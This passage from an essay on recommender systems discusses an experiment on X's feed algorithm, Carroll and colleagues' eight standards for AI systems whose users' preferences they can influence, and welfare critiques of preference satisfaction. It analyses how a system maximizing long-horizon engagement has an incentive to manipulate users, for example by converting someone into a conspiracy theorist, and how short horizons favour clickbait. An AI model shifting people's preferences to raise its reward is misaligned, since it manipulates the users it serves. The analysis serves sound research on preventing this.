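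Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these views. That group was three times as large, so the missing effect can't be due to a small sample. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about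 the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative political activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was turned off. Political opinions aren't the same as desires for content, and some people may have just learned something. But a follow is a request to see more, so the algorithm had changed what users asked for. This also makes the chronological feed a weaker baseline. In the audit of Twitter's timeline, for instance, an earlier algorithm may have suggested some of the accounts people followed.

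Lasting changes in behaviour don't always mean that preferences have changed. Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of the celebrities' bedtime videos to the recommender having detected tastes its users already had. They suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to uncover hidden preferences. A user model has to distinguish newly detected preferences from changed ones, and it can do so only if its training data include cases where similar people were offered different things.

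### Eight standards and their costs

Even a company that could make that separation perfectly would still have to decide whether A or C is the right recommendation. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice for recommenders, chatbots and other AI systems. They let the function that scores each outcome, $R_\theta$, depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the system can influence. Any objective must then specify which $\theta$ to use when scoring outcomes. They compare eight such objectives, assuming that the system knows every $R_\theta$ and how $\theta$ changes.

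The table applies the eight to the example over three periods. It assumes that the user's ratings change only after heavy exposure to C, and that without the platform the user would find something worth 5 in each period.

| Standard | Preferences that count | Shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those at each moment | C | Rewards shifts that pay off later |
| Final | Those at the end | C | Ignores every earlier objection |
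| Initial | Those at the start | A | Locks in early tastes |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | A | Can't help people do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | A | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic | Those now, for the next step only | A | Misses later harm |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Depends | Someone has to choose |
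| Unambiguous improvement | All those the user could come to have | A | Often leaves nothing to do |

The real-time standard sounds the most natural, and it is roughly what a recommender uses when it is trained with reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first such video is worth −100 to him and each later one 100, so the total is positive from the third step on, and the standard favors converting him. They prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible shift from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the shift than it can be without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the shift.

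Shortening the horizon removes that incentive but creates one to serve clickbait. The system will serve it because it scores well now, even though it makes people distrust the feed later. Only a longer horizon would capture that loss of trust.

The final standard creates a problem for any plan to ask people afterwards whether they were glad. Their answers are useful for checking a system that ranks by something else, but using them as the objective rewards the system for making people easy to please.

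The initial standard appears to remove the incentive to influence anyone, but it can still do harm. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will act to keep him one. The standard can even lead a system to change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Derek, a character the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system optimizing for his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though each step scores −10 by his new preferences. His case also illustrates, in extreme form, the objection that stated wants may be mere aspirations.

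Baselines like those in the 2022 penalty avoid some of this, but they give no credit for improving what users want, such as when someone learns to love string quartets they would never have come across on their own. Tutors and therapists are useful because they change people in ways that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which they call ParetoUD, permits influence that every version of the person would accept. A policy $\pi$ must satisfy

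$$E\Big[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] \;\ge\; E\Big[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \text{no action}\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

and among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other improves on for one version of the person without making another worse off. In the example, doing nothing is worth 15. Showing A gives 18 by both the earlier and the later ratings, so it passes. Showing C gives 27 by the later ratings but only 6 by the earlier ones, so it fails. If the user could find something worth 7 a period without the platform, A would fail as well, and the platform should leave them alone. In Bob's case, too, inaction is the only policy that passes.

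They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make value judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do so.

### Does satisfying preferences justify a recommender?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question the aim of recommending what users want. Recommenders are usually said to estimate people's preferences and use them to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this assumes people are better off when they get what they prefer. That is a claim about welfare, and it needs a coherent theory of how choice, preference and welfare are related. They argue that research on recommenders lacks one and relies on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. It is therefore doubtful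 whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

The criticism is most damaging to systems that rank by clicks. A system that infers utility at least has an explicit model of how its data relate to what people want. But the model still depends on the assumptions that satisfying a considered preference is good for the person and that the preference is independent of the system. In the example, the platform's prediction comes true because showing C raises C to 9.

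One possible reply is to keep preference satisfaction as the goal but count only informed preferences. Fumagalli defends this view against the main objections from economics and philosophy in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. It would discount a score of 9 for conspiracy videos if the score rests on false beliefs. It doesn't help with string quartets or silly clips, where the user may be fully informed before and after the shift.

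A better reply treats people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, and gives up the claim that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) develops this view for public policies that change what people want. In its example, Simon would sell his football tickets for €20 when he is thinking about his career, for €30 when he is thinking about the match, and for €100 when he wrongly believes they are for seats. We discard the €100 figure because it rests on a mistake. There is no single true price behind the other two. The tickets are worth somewhere between €20 and €30 to Simon, and other evidence about what is good for him may narrow that range but can't justify a figure outside it.

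In the example, C is worth between 2 and 9 and A is worth 6, so the user's preferences alone don't determine which is better. The platform could look at other evidence, such as whether people who watch C sleep worse, or whether those who stop miss it. If the user had rated C 7 before the exposure and 9 after it, C would be worth more than A by either rating. The limits also guard against paternalism, since the platform may not impose something the user would not choose in any state of mind.

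On this view, someone who ranks by inferred utility need only claim that considered judgements are better evidence than clicks and that following people's own judgements is a legitimate way to choose for them. They don't have to claim that the system maximizes welfare. This answer seems sufficient for ordinary recommendations, where tastes hardly change. It is weaker for a feed that someone uses for hours a day over many years. The range may become too wide to decide much, and a rule that discards mistaken preferences doesn't exclude tastes that a platform has produced through repetition alone.

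Checking a new taste against the person's other goals, such as a wish to run a marathon, works only if those goals haven't changed too. The same article describes how residents of Ljubljana protested against plans for a car-free centre but approved of it once it was in place. They may have learned that it was better than they had feared or just got used to it, and by then their other attitudes could also have changed.

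*Recommended Selves* suggests a different test, authenticity, based on self-understanding and on whether people's wills are in alignment. No one has turned this into a measurement for a feed, but a platform could begin by asking people which tastes they would like to acquire. The 2024 analysis has no direct way to represent such wishes, which it lists as a limitation, but some of CTRL-Rec's invented requests already express them. If someone asks a feed to teach them to enjoy string quartets and is glad of it a year later, their earlier and later selves agree, so the platform doesn't have to choose between them.
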